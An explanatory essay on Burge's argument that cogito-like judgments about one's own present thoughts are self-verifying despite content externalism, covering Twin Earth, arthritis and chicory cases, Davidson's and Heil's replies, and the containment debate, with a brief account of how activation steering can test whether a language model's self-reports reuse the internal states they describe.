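# Self-verifying judgments about one's own thoughts, and whether AI self-reports reuse the states they describe

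## Why does it seem hard to know one's own thoughts if their content depends on the world?

Philosophers use "self-knowledge" to mean a person's knowledge of their own mental states: what they are thinking, believing, wanting or fearing. It seems unusually easy to get. A person has to look or listen to find out whether the kettle is on, but apparently not to find out whether they are thinking about it. Since the 1970s, however, many philosophers have held that what a person thinks depends partly on surroundings they may know very little about. These two ideas seem to conflict. In 1988 the American philosopher Tyler Burge tried to keep both by arguing that a small class of judgments about one's own present thoughts cannot pick out the wrong thought. A related question now arises for language models, the AI systems that generate text. They also produce statements about their own internal states,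 and researchers can inspect and alter those states directly.

### Twin Earth

Philosophers usually introduce the problem with a thought experiment from Hilary Putnam's *Meaning and Reference* (1973). Putnam imagined a planet, Twin Earth, that matches Earth in almost every detail. People there speak English, but the liquid that falls as rain and fills the lakes is a different compound from H2O, with a long formula that Putnam shortened to XYZ. In ordinary conditions, nobody could tell the two liquids apart. Oscar lives on Earth in 1750, and his duplicate, Twin Oscar, lives on Twin Earth. They have the same feelings and the same interior monologue, and neither knows the chemistry that would distinguish the liquids. Both say "water is wet", but Oscar's remark is about H2O and Twin Oscar's is about XYZ, which philosophers usually call "twin water".

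Putnam (1975), in *The meaning of 'meaning'*, appealed to the way people explain words like "water" to argue that the two men are not both talking about watery stuff in general. Someone who points at a glass and says "this liquid is called water" means that the word applies to whatever is the same liquid as the one in the glass, not to anything that resembles it. It may take chemists a long time to settle which liquids are the same. So a bottle of XYZ on a table in London in 1750 would not have contained water, even if Oscar had called it water and nobody alive could have corrected him.

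Philosophers had assumed that knowing what a word means is a matter of being in a certain psychological state, and that a word's meaning determines its extension, the set of things the word is true of. Putnam argued that these assumptions cannot both be true, because the two Oscars share a psychological state but the word "water" has a different extension for each of them. He concluded that meanings "just ain't in the head".

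This conclusion is about words, and a reader could accept it while insisting that the two men have the same thoughts. Burge (1979), in *Individualism and the mental*, extended the conclusion to thoughts. He described a patient who has many true beliefs about his arthritis, such as that he has had it for years and that it hurts more in his wrists than in his ankles. The patient also believes, falsely, that it has spread to his thigh. His doctor tells him that this is impossible, since arthritis is an inflammation of the joints. Burge then imagined the patient living the same life, with the same body and pains and using the same words, but among people who also apply "arthritis" to various ailments outside the joints. In that community the word does not mean arthritis, and the patient has had no other way to acquire the concept. He therefore does not believe that he has arthritis in his thigh.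 He believes something else, which may well be true. The patient's beliefs differ between the two cases because other people use a word differently, even though everything inside him is the same.

### A real case: chicory and endive

The argument does not need an imaginary planet or an imaginary dictionary. In British English, according to the Oxford Learner's Dictionaries' *chicory* entry, "chicory" is a small pale plant with bitter leaves, which North Americans call endive. The companion entry, Oxford Learner's Dictionaries' *endive*, completes the exchange: British "endive" is a plant with curly green leaves, which North Americans call chicory. (Shops and cookbooks are less orderly. The food writer Alan Davidson, in the entry *Chicory and Endive* (2014), warned of "much confusion" over the names, in French as well as English.)

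Suppose a Londoner and a Chicagoan each say "chicory is delicious", but the word refers to a different plant for each of them. Both know only that chicory is some sort of bitter salad leaf, and neither could tell the two plants apart on a plate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Externalism and Self-Knowledge* (2013) presents a similar pair as an everyday Twin Earth. The two speakers may be alike inside in every respect that matters, but the reference differs because each defers to a different community of growers, grocers and cooks. If what they think depends on what they refer to, they are thinking different things.

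In Putnam's case, readers have to overlook the fact that nobody on a planet without H2O could really be Oscar's duplicate, because human bodies are mostly water. The salad case has the clear advantage of avoiding this problem, since human bodies aren't made of chicory. However, no actual Londoner matches a Chicagoan neuron for neuron, so a sceptic could say that some difference between their two heads accounts for the difference in what they think. It is hard to see which difference that would be, because neither of them can say anything about one plant that would not also fit the other.

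These cases support **externalism**, the view that the content of a thought depends partly on the thinker's environment, such as the chemistry of the local liquid or the habits of the local speakers. Burge calls it anti-individualism. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Tyler Burge* describes it as a view that serious philosophers now rarely question, which slightly overstates the agreement. The Stanford article lists many who reject it, including John Searle and Noam Chomsky, and others who restrict it by adding a second, "narrow" kind of content that depends only on what is inside the thinker. Philosophers in either group can avoid the difficulty that follows, at least for thoughts with narrow content, but it remains for everyone else.

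### The conflict with self-knowledge

In *Externalism and Knowledge of Content*, Gibbons (1996) illustrates the difficulty with his own belief that water is wet. He believes that he has this belief, and leaving aside self-deception and conceptual confusion, it is hard to see how he could be wrong about that. But if he had grown up on Twin Earth, he would report a belief about twin water just as confidently. He cannot tell by introspection which planet he grew up on, and the two beliefs feel the same, so it is unclear how he knows which one he has.

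Set out as an argument, the worry runs as follows.

1. If externalism is true, what Oscar is thinking depends on whether the liquid around him is H2O or XYZ.
2. Oscar cannot find out which liquid it is without investigating his surroundings.
3. So Oscar cannot know what he is thinking without investigating his surroundings.

The conclusion is hard to accept because people report what they are thinking without first having a sample tested in a laboratory. Philosophers say that people know their own thoughts "from the armchair", meaning by some route other than the five senses, and step 3 would rule that out.

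The argument is weak as it stands. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Externalism and Self-Knowledge*, philosophers on both sides usually reject it because people can know something without knowing what makes that knowledge possible. A child can see that a tomato is red without having heard of the retina. Similarly, the liquid in the lakes might help determine what Oscar is thinking without his having to check it first.

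This reply leaves open a worry about telling thoughts apart. Someone who cannot tell two sisters apart by sight does not ordinarily know, from a glimpse, which of them has just walked past. Oscar cannot tell a water thought from a twin-water thought by reflection alone, so it is natural to suspect that he does not know which one he is having. This suspicion is much harder to answer than the three-step argument, and most of the later debate about Burge concerns it.

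Another argument, published by Michael McKinsey in 1991, starts from the opposite assumption, that Oscar knows by reflection alone that he is thinking that water is wet. Suppose he has also read Putnam and Burge and worked out, again by reflection alone, that nobody can think this unless some condition holds in their environment, for instance that water exists. He can then deduce that water exists. But nobody should be able to establish the existence of a liquid by reflection alone, and McKinsey attributed this problem to combining externalism with this kind of self-knowledge.

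McKinsey's argument is weakest in its inference from what Oscar thinks to what his environment contains. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the Twin Earth story rests on the assumption that dealings with water are enough to give Oscar thoughts about water, which doesn't imply that they are the only way to get such thoughts. Burge allowed that a solitary thinker on a waterless planet might arrive at the concept by theorising about a molecule of hydrogen and oxygen. McKinsey's defenders have loosened the condition in response (either water exists, or a community with the concept of water does), and the debate has gone on for decades. Even if McKinsey is right, his argument threatens only the idea that Oscar has a way of finding out what he thinks that isn't open to other people, and he might still be better placed than anyone else to know what he thinks.

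**Compatibilism**, in this debate, is the view that externalism is consistent with knowing one's own thoughts without investigating the environment. Burge is a compatibilist. Incompatibilists deny that the two are consistent, and they disagree about which to give up. Most reject externalism, because self-knowledge of this kind seems too obvious to deny. A minority reject the self-knowledge instead, and they can cite psychological research in which people turn out to be poor judges of their own minds.

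### Order, content, vehicle and attitude

Much of the argument over Burge's position turns on distinctions that everyday talk about "thoughts" tends to blur.

A **first-order thought** is about the world, such as the thought that water is wet, while a **second-order judgment** is about one's own thought, such as the judgment that one is thinking that water is wet. Oscar can be wrong about the world, and the question is whether he can also be wrong about what he is thinking. A **self-ascription** is any judgment or statement that attributes a mental or representational state to oneself. The term covers spoken and printed sentences as well as silent judgments, so it applies to a language model's output without prejudging whether the model has a mind.

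The **content** of a thought is what it says or is about, and its **vehicle** is the physical or computational item that carries that content. The same type of vehicle can carry different contents. Oscar's and Twin Oscar's brains are in matching states, but Oscar's thought is about water and Twin Oscar's is about twin water. Philosophers use the word "thought" sometimes for the content, sometimes for the vehicle and sometimes for both, so the claim that a second-order judgment "contains" a first-order thought is ambiguous. It could mean that the judgment's content includes the thought's content or, more strongly, that the judgment and the thought share a single brain state.

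The content of a thought differs from the **attitude** a person takes towards it. Gibbons compared believing that the water is boiling with wanting it to be boiling, two different attitudes with the same content. The difficulty externalism raises is about content. Oscar has no doubt that he believes, rather than merely hopes, that water is wet; the difficulty is about what "water" contributes to his belief. How people know their attitudes is a separate problem. Gibbons offered a theory of how people know the contents of their thoughts, but admitted that he had none for attitudes.

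### How a language model produces a sentence

Nobody can replace one of Oscar's thoughts with another to see whether his reports change to match, but experimenters can do something close to this with a language model.

A language model continues a text one **token** (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Given the question "How many legs does the animal that spins webs have?", the model turns each token into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes it through a stack of **layers**. The vector that the layers update is called the **residual stream**. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee et al., 2026) describes it as a shared memory that every layer reads from and writes to. At the first layer, it encodes little more than which token is at that position. Each later layer reads it, along with information from earlier positions, and adds to it.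 After the last layer, a fixed matrix converts the vector into a score for every token in the vocabulary. The model uses these scores to choose the next token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

An **activation** is the set of numbers that the network computes at a given layer and position. Activations can represent ideas that never appear in the text. The web-spinning question is an example from Neuronpedia, a website for exploring the internals of models. The model Qwen answers it correctly without first writing out any reasoning, even though the question doesn't contain the word "spider".

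A **concept vector** is a direction in the space of activations that represents a concept. Researchers often obtain one by recording activations on text about the concept and subtracting the average activation on other text. To add the concept, an experimenter pauses the computation at some layer and replaces the activation *h* with *h* + *αv*, where *v* is the concept vector and *α* sets the strength. The remaining layers then run on the altered activation. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, added known concepts this way and measured how doing so changed what the models reported about themselves.

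To exchange two concepts, the experimenter writes the activation as *h* = *av*₁ + *bv*₂ + *r*, where *v*₁ and *v*₂ are the concept vectors and *r* is the part at right angles to both, then swaps the coefficients to get *bv*₁ + *av*₂ + *r*, leaving the rest of the activation unchanged. If *v*₁ stands for spider and *v*₂ for ant, and the model uses that representation to count legs, its answer should change from eight to six. If the answer stays at eight, that would suggest that the model reached it by another route or that the vectors failed to capture the concepts. Observing the activation alone could not show whether the model uses the representation, because a network may hold information that it never uses.

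### From Oscar to the model

Burge's answer on Oscar's behalf was that anyone who judges "I am thinking that water is wet" is already thinking that water is wet, so they can't ascribe the wrong thought to themselves. Whether that answer works for people depends on whether the judgment really contains the thought, how many self-ascriptions are of this kind, and whether being unable to go wrong is the same as knowing.

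A language model can also output the sentence "I am representing that *p*". It might produce that sentence using the same representation of *p* that it uses elsewhere in its computation, a new representation caused by the first, or something independent of the first, such as a phrase common in its training text. Does anything like Burge's answer hold for the model?

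## How does Burge argue that we cannot misidentify the thought we are thinking?

Burge's argument in *Individualism and Self-Knowledge* (1988) starts from Descartes. Descartes tried to doubt everything he could, and found that he could not doubt that he was thinking, because doubting is a kind of thinking. Philosophers call this observation the cogito, from the Latin for "I think".

The bare cogito, "I am now thinking", doesn't help Oscar much, because it leaves out what he is thinking and so is true whether he has water or twin water in mind. Burge was interested in versions that include the content. The lecture notes *Burge on 'basic self-knowledge'* (2004) quote one of his examples, "I think (with this very thought) that writing requires concentration". Borgoni, in *Basic self-knowledge and transparency*, lists others, such as "I hereby judge that Los Angeles is at the same latitude as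 North Africa". Burge called present-tense judgments of this form **cogito-like judgments** and the knowledge they express "basic self-knowledge".

The words in brackets make the judgment about the very thought the speaker is thinking in making it. Without them, "I think that writing requires concentration" could report a settled opinion, which the speaker holds even when asleep. The sentence "this sentence has five words" refers to itself in much the same way, so a reader can check it without first finding another sentence.

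### The argument in steps

With Oscar as the thinker, Burge's reasoning goes like this.

1. Oscar judges that he is thinking, with this very thought, that water is wet.
2. He cannot make this judgment without thinking that water is wet, because that is the thought he ascribes to himself.
3. So making the judgment makes it true.
4. If externalism is true, Oscar's surroundings help to determine which thought he is thinking.
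5. The judgment takes the content it ascribes from that same thought. So whatever determines what Oscar is thinking also determines what he ascribes to himself.
6. Oscar does not have to pick the thought out from among others before he ascribes it, so there is no act of picking out that could go wrong.

Step 2 uses "thinking" in a weak sense. To think that water is wet, in this sense, is only to have the thought in mind, which a person can do while doubting it. Sawyer (1998), in *Privileged Access to the World*, gives the example of someone who wonders whether they are entertaining a certain thought. Wondering about this already involves entertaining the thought, so the answer has to be yes. Sawyer assumes that every attitude towards a content, such as desiring or fearing it, involves thinking it in this sense. The assumption is plausible, but the reverse doesn't hold, since a person can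 have a thought in mind without believing or fearing it. So the argument as it stands covers thinking, and how far it extends to other attitudes is a separate question.

Step 3 is what Burge meant by calling these judgments **self-verifying**. In his words, "making these judgements itself makes them true".

Burge wrote that the reflexive judgment "simply inherits the content of the first order thought", in a passage quoted in Jackman's *Deference and Self-Knowledge*. His example was "I hereby judge that water is a liquid". To think this knowledgeably, he held, a person has to be able to think that water is a liquid and, at the same time, to ascribe that thought to themselves. They don't also have to investigate the conditions that make the judgment possible.

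Step 6 is easiest to see by contrast with ordinary identification. A birdwatcher sees a small brown bird, considers the likely species and decides it is a reed warbler. The classification is separate from the bird, so it may not match. **Misidentification** of a thought would be a similar mistake, in which someone believes they are in one state when they are in another. But on Burge's account, Oscar never compares a thought in front of him with descriptions of water thoughts and twin-water thoughts. He knows which thought it is "simply by thinking it while exercising second-order, self-ascriptive powers", in another phrase from the lecture notes.

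Burge's argument relies on **containment**, the claim that the first-order thought is part of the judgment about it. Philosophers disagree about how literally to take this claim.

### Being self-verifying and inheriting content

Steps 3 and 5 make different claims, though they are easy to confuse. A self-verifying judgment is true whenever anyone makes it, whereas the claim that a judgment inherits its content is about where the content it ascribes comes from.

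Self-verification and the inheritance of content can occur separately. "I exist" and "I am now thinking" are self-verifying, but they ascribe no particular content, so they have none to inherit. Gibbons's theory gives a case of inheritance without self-verification, in which a conscious belief that the water is boiling causes a second belief, that one believes the water is boiling. The second belief gets the concepts of water and boiling from the first, but it has to get the concept of believing from somewhere else, because the first belief doesn't contain it. Gibbons compared this with a man opening his kitchen cupboards to look for water. Nothing in his movements represents water, but they count as looking for water because of the thoughts that cause them.

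Beliefs produced in this way inherit their content, but they are not self-verifying, because the first-order thought and the belief about it are two states linked by a causal process. Gibbons allowed that second-order beliefs can also arise in other ways, such as when people apply a psychological theory to themselves, and that some of those beliefs are false.

A cogito-like judgment has both features, and it needs both. Without them, Oscar could be wrong because he was not having a thought at all, or because his thought had a different content from the one he ascribed. The act of judging supplies a thought, so he must be having one, and inheritance ensures that the content he ascribes is the content of that thought.

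Inheritance answers the worry about Twin Earth. Suppose Oscar judges that he believes tap water is safe to drink, but his habit of boiling it shows that he doesn't believe this. He is wrong about himself, but he has not mixed up water with twin water, because the word "water" stands for the same concept in his self-ascription as in the rest of his thinking. Inheritance can therefore prevent this confusion even when the judgment is false. Self-verification gives a stronger guarantee but applies to fewer judgments.

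### Oscar and Twin Oscar

Applied to the two planets, the argument gives these results.

| | Oscar, on Earth | Twin Oscar, on Twin Earth |
|---|---|---|
| Local liquid | H2O | XYZ |
| First-order thought | that water is wet | that twin water is wet |
| Words for the self-ascription | "I am thinking that water is wet" | "I am thinking that water is wet" |
| What he ascribes to himself | thinking that water is wet | thinking that twin water is wet |
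| Is the self-ascription true? | Yes | Yes |

The two men use the same words for their self-ascriptions, and each says something true. Twin Oscar has never encountered H2O, so "water" means twin water whenever he uses it, including after "I am thinking that". If different surroundings had changed his first-order thought, they would have changed his self-ascription to match, even if he knew no chemistry.

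To misidentify his thought, Oscar would have to think that water is wet while judging that he is thinking that twin water is wet. The word "water" would then need one content in the thought and another in the judgment, each with its own source. On Earth in 1750, Oscar has no source for the second content, because he has never encountered XYZ, has never spoken to anyone who has, and has no theory about it.

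Other people can make the mistake that Oscar can't. Sawyer points out that philosophers who discuss Twin Earth credit themselves with both concepts, so they can attribute the wrong thought to someone by forgetting which planet that person lives on. Susan, Sawyer's example of a person on Earth, would not make this mistake about her friends, because she has the concept of water but not its Twin Earth counterpart. Her twin has only the counterpart, so however well she reads the people around her, she could never attribute to Susan the belief that water tastes good.

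The argument also covers a thinker who moves between planets. Suppose someone carries Oscar to Twin Earth while he sleeps. When he wakes, points to a glass of XYZ and says "that's water", he is wrong, because his word still means H2O. But if he judges that he is thinking that the glass contains water, he is right. After some years of living with XYZ and talking to Twin Earth's speakers, he can call the liquid "water" and be right, because the word now expresses the concept of twin water. The content of his self-ascriptions changes too, without his noticing, but as Jackman notes, each one is self-verifying when he makes it. The philosopher Paul Boghossian used such journeys to argue that the traveller does not know what he is thinking, but this objection does not challenge the truth of the traveller's present-tense judgments.

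### The comparison with perception

Burge held that Oscar can know his thoughts without first finding out what they depend on. He relied on the point that the child and the tomato illustrated, and called it "a fundamental mistake" to demand such an investigation before granting someone perceptual knowledge. Similarly, a driver who sees a barn from the road can know that it is a barn without walking round the back to check that it isn't a painted front.

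In the lecture notes' barn example, the driver on the road could not tell a barn from a good façade, just as Oscar cannot tell a water thought from a twin-water thought by reflection. Yet it would be odd to conclude that nobody ever knows by looking that something is a barn. Jackman makes the same point about his parents, whom he knows when he sees them even though he could not distinguish them from their Twin Earth counterparts. So a person can sometimes know that something is an F without being able to tell it apart from everything that resembles an F.

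This weakens the comparison with the two sisters but doesn't defeat it. Someone who glimpses one sister doesn't know which one it was because the other might easily have been there instead. Nobody has that reason to worry about duplicates on a distant planet. Philosophers who press the objection therefore look for cases where the other thought is a realistic possibility, such as Oscar's journeys or the traveller who talks about chicory on both sides of the Atlantic.

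The lecture notes point out that the comparison removes an objection but doesn't explain how self-knowledge works. To explain this, Burge pointed to two differences between perception and basic self-knowledge.

The first is that perception is open to what Burge called brute errors. Larkin, in *Burge on our privileged access to the external world*, quotes his account of them as errors that do not result from carelessness, malfunction or irrationality on the perceiver's part. The driver may have excellent eyes, look carefully and reason well, and still be wrong because a film company put up a façade the day before. Such errors are possible because the nature of physical objects does not depend on how anyone perceives them, and because a perceiver's causal connection to them depends on circumstances that can go wrong. The barn would be the same if she had taken another road. The thought in a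 cogito-like judgment is not independent in this way, because Oscar thinks that thought in making the judgment and the judgment could not have occurred without it.

The other difference is that several people can be equally well placed to see the same barn, but nobody else is as well placed as Oscar to know his thoughts. Burge held that the self-verifying character of the judgments helps to explain both differences. Only Oscar can make a judgment about his thought by thinking it, so everyone else has to work out what he is thinking from what he says and does.

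Burge also made a wider claim, quoted in *Content Skepticism and Reliable Self-Knowledge*, that brute mistakes are impossible in all cases of authoritative self-knowledge, and that errors there "indicate something wrong with the thinker". A man can still be mistaken when he sincerely says he has forgiven his brother, but the mistake is a symptom of self-deception rather than bad luck with his surroundings. The argument about cogito-like judgments does not establish this wider claim, because judging that one has forgiven somebody doesn't make it so. Burge later defended the claim separately, by appealing to the role that judgments about one's own attitudes play in critical reasoning.

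Burge also thought that Descartes expected too much of self-knowledge, and he rejected one of Descartes's inferences from it. Descartes believed that he could know his thoughts while suspending judgment about the physical world, and inferred that the nature of those thoughts did not depend on that world. But Oscar can know that he is thinking that water is wet without knowing what makes this a thought about water. If he concluded that his thoughts would be the same on any planet, he would be making a philosophical mistake that his authority about what he is thinking does not prevent.

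### Davidson's reply

Donald Davidson answered the same worry, that externalism threatens self-knowledge, in *Knowing One's Own Mind* (1987). He remarked there that Burge apparently saw no such threat but had not explained why. Burge's own paper appeared the following year.

Davidson thought the worry depended on two assumptions. One is that a thought is not wholly in the head if people identify it by its relation to something outside the head. The other is that a person can know a thought in the special first-person way only if it is wholly in the head.

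He answered the first with an analogy. A burn counts as sunburn only if the sun caused it, but sunburn is still a condition of the skin. A lamp could leave another person's skin in exactly the same condition, and that person would not be sunburned. Similarly, a thought can be a state of Oscar's body even though it is about water partly because of its history.

Davidson saw a problem with the sunburn analogy. A doctor who can examine only the skin cannot tell whether the sun or a lamp burned it, so perhaps Oscar, who can examine only his mind, cannot tell whether he is thinking about water. Davidson replied that Oscar doesn't examine his mind at all. He blamed the problem on a traditional picture of the mind as a theatre in which the self watches objects. If having a thought meant having an object before the mind, and that object's identity determined which thought it was, a person could always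 be wrong about what they were thinking, because nobody knows everything about any object. Davidson therefore rejected such objects, arguing that people can have beliefs and wishes without having anything in the mind to inspect.

Davidson then offered an explanation of why people have authority about their own thoughts. In the most basic cases, what a person's words mean depends on what regularly causes them to apply those words. If seeing the moon, and nothing else, leads someone to accept a certain sentence, the sentence probably means something like "there's the moon". An interpreter has to work this out from scattered evidence and may get it wrong. The speaker is in no position to wonder whether she generally applies her own words to the right things, because whatever she regularly applies them to gives them their meaning. In his words, "nothing could count as someone regularly misapplying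 her own words". Speakers on Earth and Twin Earth use the same words when asked what they believe, and both are right, because an interpreter has to take each speaker's words differently.

Davidson's reply covers much more than Burge's, but it offers a weaker assurance. It applies to beliefs, desires and intentions, including ones that the speaker isn't thinking about at the time. Davidson said that people make mistakes about what they believe and want. He held that such mistakes could not be the standard case, but he took this as a fact to be explained and did not argue for it. Burge's account explains why a particular judgment about a particular present thought could not have picked out a different one. Davidson's does not, because being right in general is compatible with being wrong on a given occasion. Davidson does explain more fully than Burge why it is a mistake to look for an inner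 act of identification.

Burge and Davidson also disagreed about how the environment affects thought. Davidson agreed that the objects that cause people to use their words help determine what those words mean, but he rejected Burge's view that other speakers' usage can do so in the way the arthritis case suggests. Davidson had believed that only inflammation caused by calcium deposits counted as arthritis. He argued that if his word nevertheless meant what the dictionary said, he was confused about his own beliefs, and his authority over them was badly compromised.

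Burge's 1988 argument suggests that a person who half understands arthritis uses the same half-understood concept in the thought and in his judgment about it, so his confusion about the disease need not make him confused about which thought he is having. Davidson's alternative seems to face a problem that Jackman raises for internalists. A patient who accepts his doctor's correction will usually say that he used to believe, falsely, that he had arthritis in his thigh. Anyone who holds that the correction changed the patient's concept has to say that the patient is now wrong about what he used to believe.

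The Swampman case in Davidson's essay shows what these arguments leave open. Lightning destroys Davidson and, by coincidence, turns a dead tree into Swampman, his exact physical replica. Swampman greets Davidson's friends and seems to write philosophy. Davidson held that it means nothing by its sounds and has no thoughts, because it has no history of interacting with the things its words appear to be about. Sawyer argues that even Swampman could not be mistaken in thinking that it had a certain concept, because without concepts it could not think this at all. Her argument rules out false self-ascriptions of concepts, but not a creature that utters the words "I am thinking that water is wet" without making any judgment.

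### Heil and the shared environment

The philosopher John Heil gave a reply much closer to Burge's in *Privileged Access* (1988). According to Gibbons, both argue that the environment determines the contents of second-order thoughts just as it does those of first-order thoughts. Sawyer adds that Heil, like Burge, is committed to some form of containment.

The claim about the environment does not depend on self-verification, so it can apply wherever someone ascribes a thought using the same concepts they use to think it, which philosophers call **redeployment**. That includes Oscar's judgments about his lasting beliefs. But a shared environment does not guarantee that Oscar is having the thought he ascribes, since it could also supply the content of a false self-ascription.

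Gibbons objected that even if the environment determines the contents of both the thought and the judgment about it, it might determine them independently, so they might not match. Oscar would then need some reason to believe that they matched, and it is hard to see how he could get one without investigating his surroundings. Gibbons thought it better to say that the first-order thought itself determines the content of the judgment about it. The environment has then already determined the thought's content by the time Oscar judges, so it doesn't matter how many environments he has lived in.

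This is a fair criticism of the claim about the environment taken alone. It has less force against the passage where Burge wrote that the judgment inherits its content, because there the first-order thought already provides the link that Gibbons wanted. For Gibbons, though, the thought provides it by causing a separate belief, and he admitted that he could not say which kinds of causation pass content on correctly. If the judgment contains the thought, as Burge's argument requires, no content has to pass from one state to another.

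Sawyer tries to do without containment. She argues that the content of a thought and the content of its self-ascription vary together because a person has only one stock of concepts for both thinking about the world and ascribing thoughts to themselves. That is enough for Oscar in 1750, who has only one concept that he could express with the word "water". It is less clearly enough for the Oscar who has lived on both planets if he gained the concept of twin water without losing the concept of water, which Gibbons thinks likely. He might use one concept to think about the sea he swam in as a child, and a moment later use the other to report that thought. Having a single stock would not prevent this mismatch, because the stock contains both concepts. A cogito-like judgment would prevent it, provided that the judgment does contain the thought it is about.

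## Does the second-order judgment really contain the first-order thought?

Two features of a cogito-like judgment might explain why Oscar cannot make it without thinking the thought he ascribes. The judgment refers to itself, through the words "with this very thought", and it seems to have the first-order thought as a part. Burge appealed to both features, but the philosopher Ted Parent has argued that the self-reference contributes nothing to the explanation.

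### Self-reference and composition

Parent objects in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Status of Self-Verifying Judgments* that self-reference guarantees only that the judgment is about itself. Burge needed to show that the judgment cannot miss the first-order thought. Similarly, a label that reads "this very label is on a jar of honey" must refer to itself, but the jar it is on may contain mustard.

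Burge's defenders could reply that the judgment contains the first-order thought, so a judgment that refers to itself also refers to that thought. But then the guarantee comes from containment, and the self-reference adds nothing. Parent accepts this. He suggests either deleting "with this very thought" or replacing it with "forthwith", which he uses simply to denote the thought that the rest of the sentence expresses. The guarantee then rests on composition alone. Parent holds that nobody can make the judgment without having the thought, for the same reason that nobody can write "I am thinking that water is wet" without writing "water is wet".

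*Infallibilism about Self-Knowledge* (Parent, 2007) rested this defence on a minimal claim about how thoughts are composed. It took no position on whether thoughts are in the head, so both externalists and their opponents can use the defence. A later version, in Parent's 2017 book, draws on the "language of thought" hypothesis that people think in mental sentences whose parts combine as words do. *Self-Reflection for the Opaque Mind*, a review of that book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, presents the argument roughly as follows.

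1. Oscar thinks that he is thinking that water is wet.
2. A person thinks that water is wet if and only if they produce the mental sentence "water is wet", and the same goes for every other thought.
3. So Oscar produces the mental sentence "I am thinking that water is wet".
4. Nobody can produce that sentence without producing the shorter sentence inside it.
5. So Oscar produces "water is wet".
6. So, by step 2, Oscar is thinking that water is wet.

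The reviewer objected to step 2, though Parent had expected most resistance to step 4. Someone who believes that John believes that Jane smokes produces "Jane smokes" as part of a longer mental sentence, but need not believe, hope or doubt that Jane smokes. So producing a mental sentence may be enough for having the thought only when the sentence stands alone, in which case step 6 doesn't follow.

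The reviewer found it plausible that anyone who thinks they are thinking that Jane smokes must at least entertain the idea that she does, but denied that entertaining an idea is an attitude. This objection matters to Parent because he defined thinking something as having some attitude towards it. It is less of a problem for Burge, who needed Oscar only to have the thought in mind.

Another critic, Finn Spicer, has argued that cogito-like judgments are not self-verifying. Stubbs (2021), in *Content Externalism and The Problem of Self-Knowledge*, traces this argument to the different truth conditions of the judgment and the first-order thought. Their truth conditions do differ, since Oscar can truly judge that he is thinking that the lake is frozen when it isn't. But this difference alone does not rule out containment, because "it is not raining" contains "it is raining" even though the two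 are never true together.

The comparison with writing has a more serious weakness. Anyone who writes "cattle" also writes "cat", but without writing about cats. Finding a shorter expression inside a longer one helps only if the shorter one keeps its usual meaning there, and philosophers disagree about whether "water is wet" does so after "I am thinking that".

### Three accounts of one sentence

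In 2006 the philosopher Aaron Zimmerman argued that whether a second-order judgment contains the first-order thought depends on what the contents of thoughts are. He compared views of content descended from Bertrand Russell's with those descended from Gottlob Frege's.

On a Russellian view, a thought's content consists of the things and properties the thought is about. The content of "water is wet" consists of water and wetness. Fregeans think this leaves something out. A Londoner who knows chicory from home might move to Chicago and meet the same plant under the name "endive". She may then think that chicory is bitter while doubting that endive is. Because there is only one plant, a Russellian has to say that what she thinks and what she doubts have the same content. A Fregean can say that the two words share a **reference**, the plant, but differ in **sense**, a way of thinking of the thing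 referred to. On a Fregean view, thoughts consist of senses.

This affects how words work after "thinks that". If "chicory" in "The Londoner thinks that chicory is bitter" referred simply to the plant, replacing it with "endive" should leave the report true, and it seems not to. Frege concluded that words in this position refer to their ordinary senses. But he also held that a word refers to something by expressing a sense, so his followers need to say which sense these words express. They may say it is the ordinary sense, as it is everywhere else, or a higher sense, which is a way of thinking of the ordinary one.

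In the table, [water is wet]₁ is the ordinary sense of the sentence, and [water is wet]₂ is a higher sense that refers to the ordinary one.

| | Russellian view | Fregean view without a hierarchy | Fregean hierarchy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content of "water is wet" | ⟨water, wetness⟩ | [water is wet]₁ | [water is wet]₁ |
| Content of "I am thinking that water is wet", said by Oscar | ⟨Oscar, thinking, ⟨water, wetness⟩⟩ | [I am thinking that]₁ + [water is wet]₁ | [I am thinking that]₁ + [water is wet]₂ |
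| Does the second content contain the first? | Yes | Yes | Not without a further principle |

On the Russellian view, the content of the judgment contains the content of the thought. Zimmerman held that, with some fairly uncontroversial assumptions, this is enough for the containment model. The argument seems to need the assumption that a person who thinks a whole content also thinks any complete thought inside it, which is open to doubt. Suppose a teacher seals the sentence "water is wet" in an envelope and names its content "Fred". A pupil who has not seen the sentence announces, "I am thinking Fred." If a name contributes only what it names, the pupil has ascribed to herself exactly what Oscar ascribes to himself, but she may not be thinking that water is wet. A Russellian can reply that she doesn't grasp what she is announcing. That seems right, but then the guarantee depends on how Oscar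 thinks the content as well as on what the content includes.

The Fregean view without a hierarchy also gives containment, and it distinguishes the Londoner's two thoughts. However, it requires one sense to have two references. Frege held that a sentence refers to its truth value, true or false, so "water is wet" on its own refers to the value true. After "I am thinking that", the sentence would express the same sense but refer to that sense. This should not happen if sense alone determines reference, so a Fregean who holds this view has to let the surrounding words help determine it. Zimmerman found the arguments against views of this kind compelling.

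The third column shows the **hierarchy of senses**. In "Burge knows that Oscar is thinking that water is wet", the last three words would express a sense one level higher still, and each further clause would add another level, without end. On this view, Oscar's judgment refers to the thought that water is wet but does not contain it. People can generally refer to a thought without having it. Oscar could judge that he is thinking Bob's favourite proposition without knowing which proposition that is, and he could easily be wrong. Zimmerman concluded that the hierarchy does not provide the Russellian view's explanation of self-verification.

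Bice (2019), in *Thoughts about Thoughts*, explains why the obvious way for a Fregean to put the ordinary sense inside the higher one fails. It would treat "the thought that" as standing for a function that takes the reference of the following sentence and returns a thought. "Snow is white" and "grass is green" are both true, so on Frege's theory they have the same reference. The function would therefore have to return two different thoughts, that snow is white and that grass is green, for the same input, which no function can do.

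### What a defender of the hierarchy can reply

Burge has himself defended Frege's hierarchy, so Zimmerman's argument suggests that two of Burge's positions conflict. They need not conflict, because the hierarchy's defenders have proposed much closer links between the levels than the one between Oscar and Bob's favourite proposition.

Some of these links come from an older dispute. Davidson objected that nobody could learn a language in which every word has infinitely many senses. As Bice recounts, Burge, Christopher Peacocke and Saul Kripke each answered that speakers need only one rule, which generates each higher sense from the one below. If Oscar reaches the higher sense through the ordinary one, it is more plausible that he cannot think the higher sense without also thinking the ordinary one.

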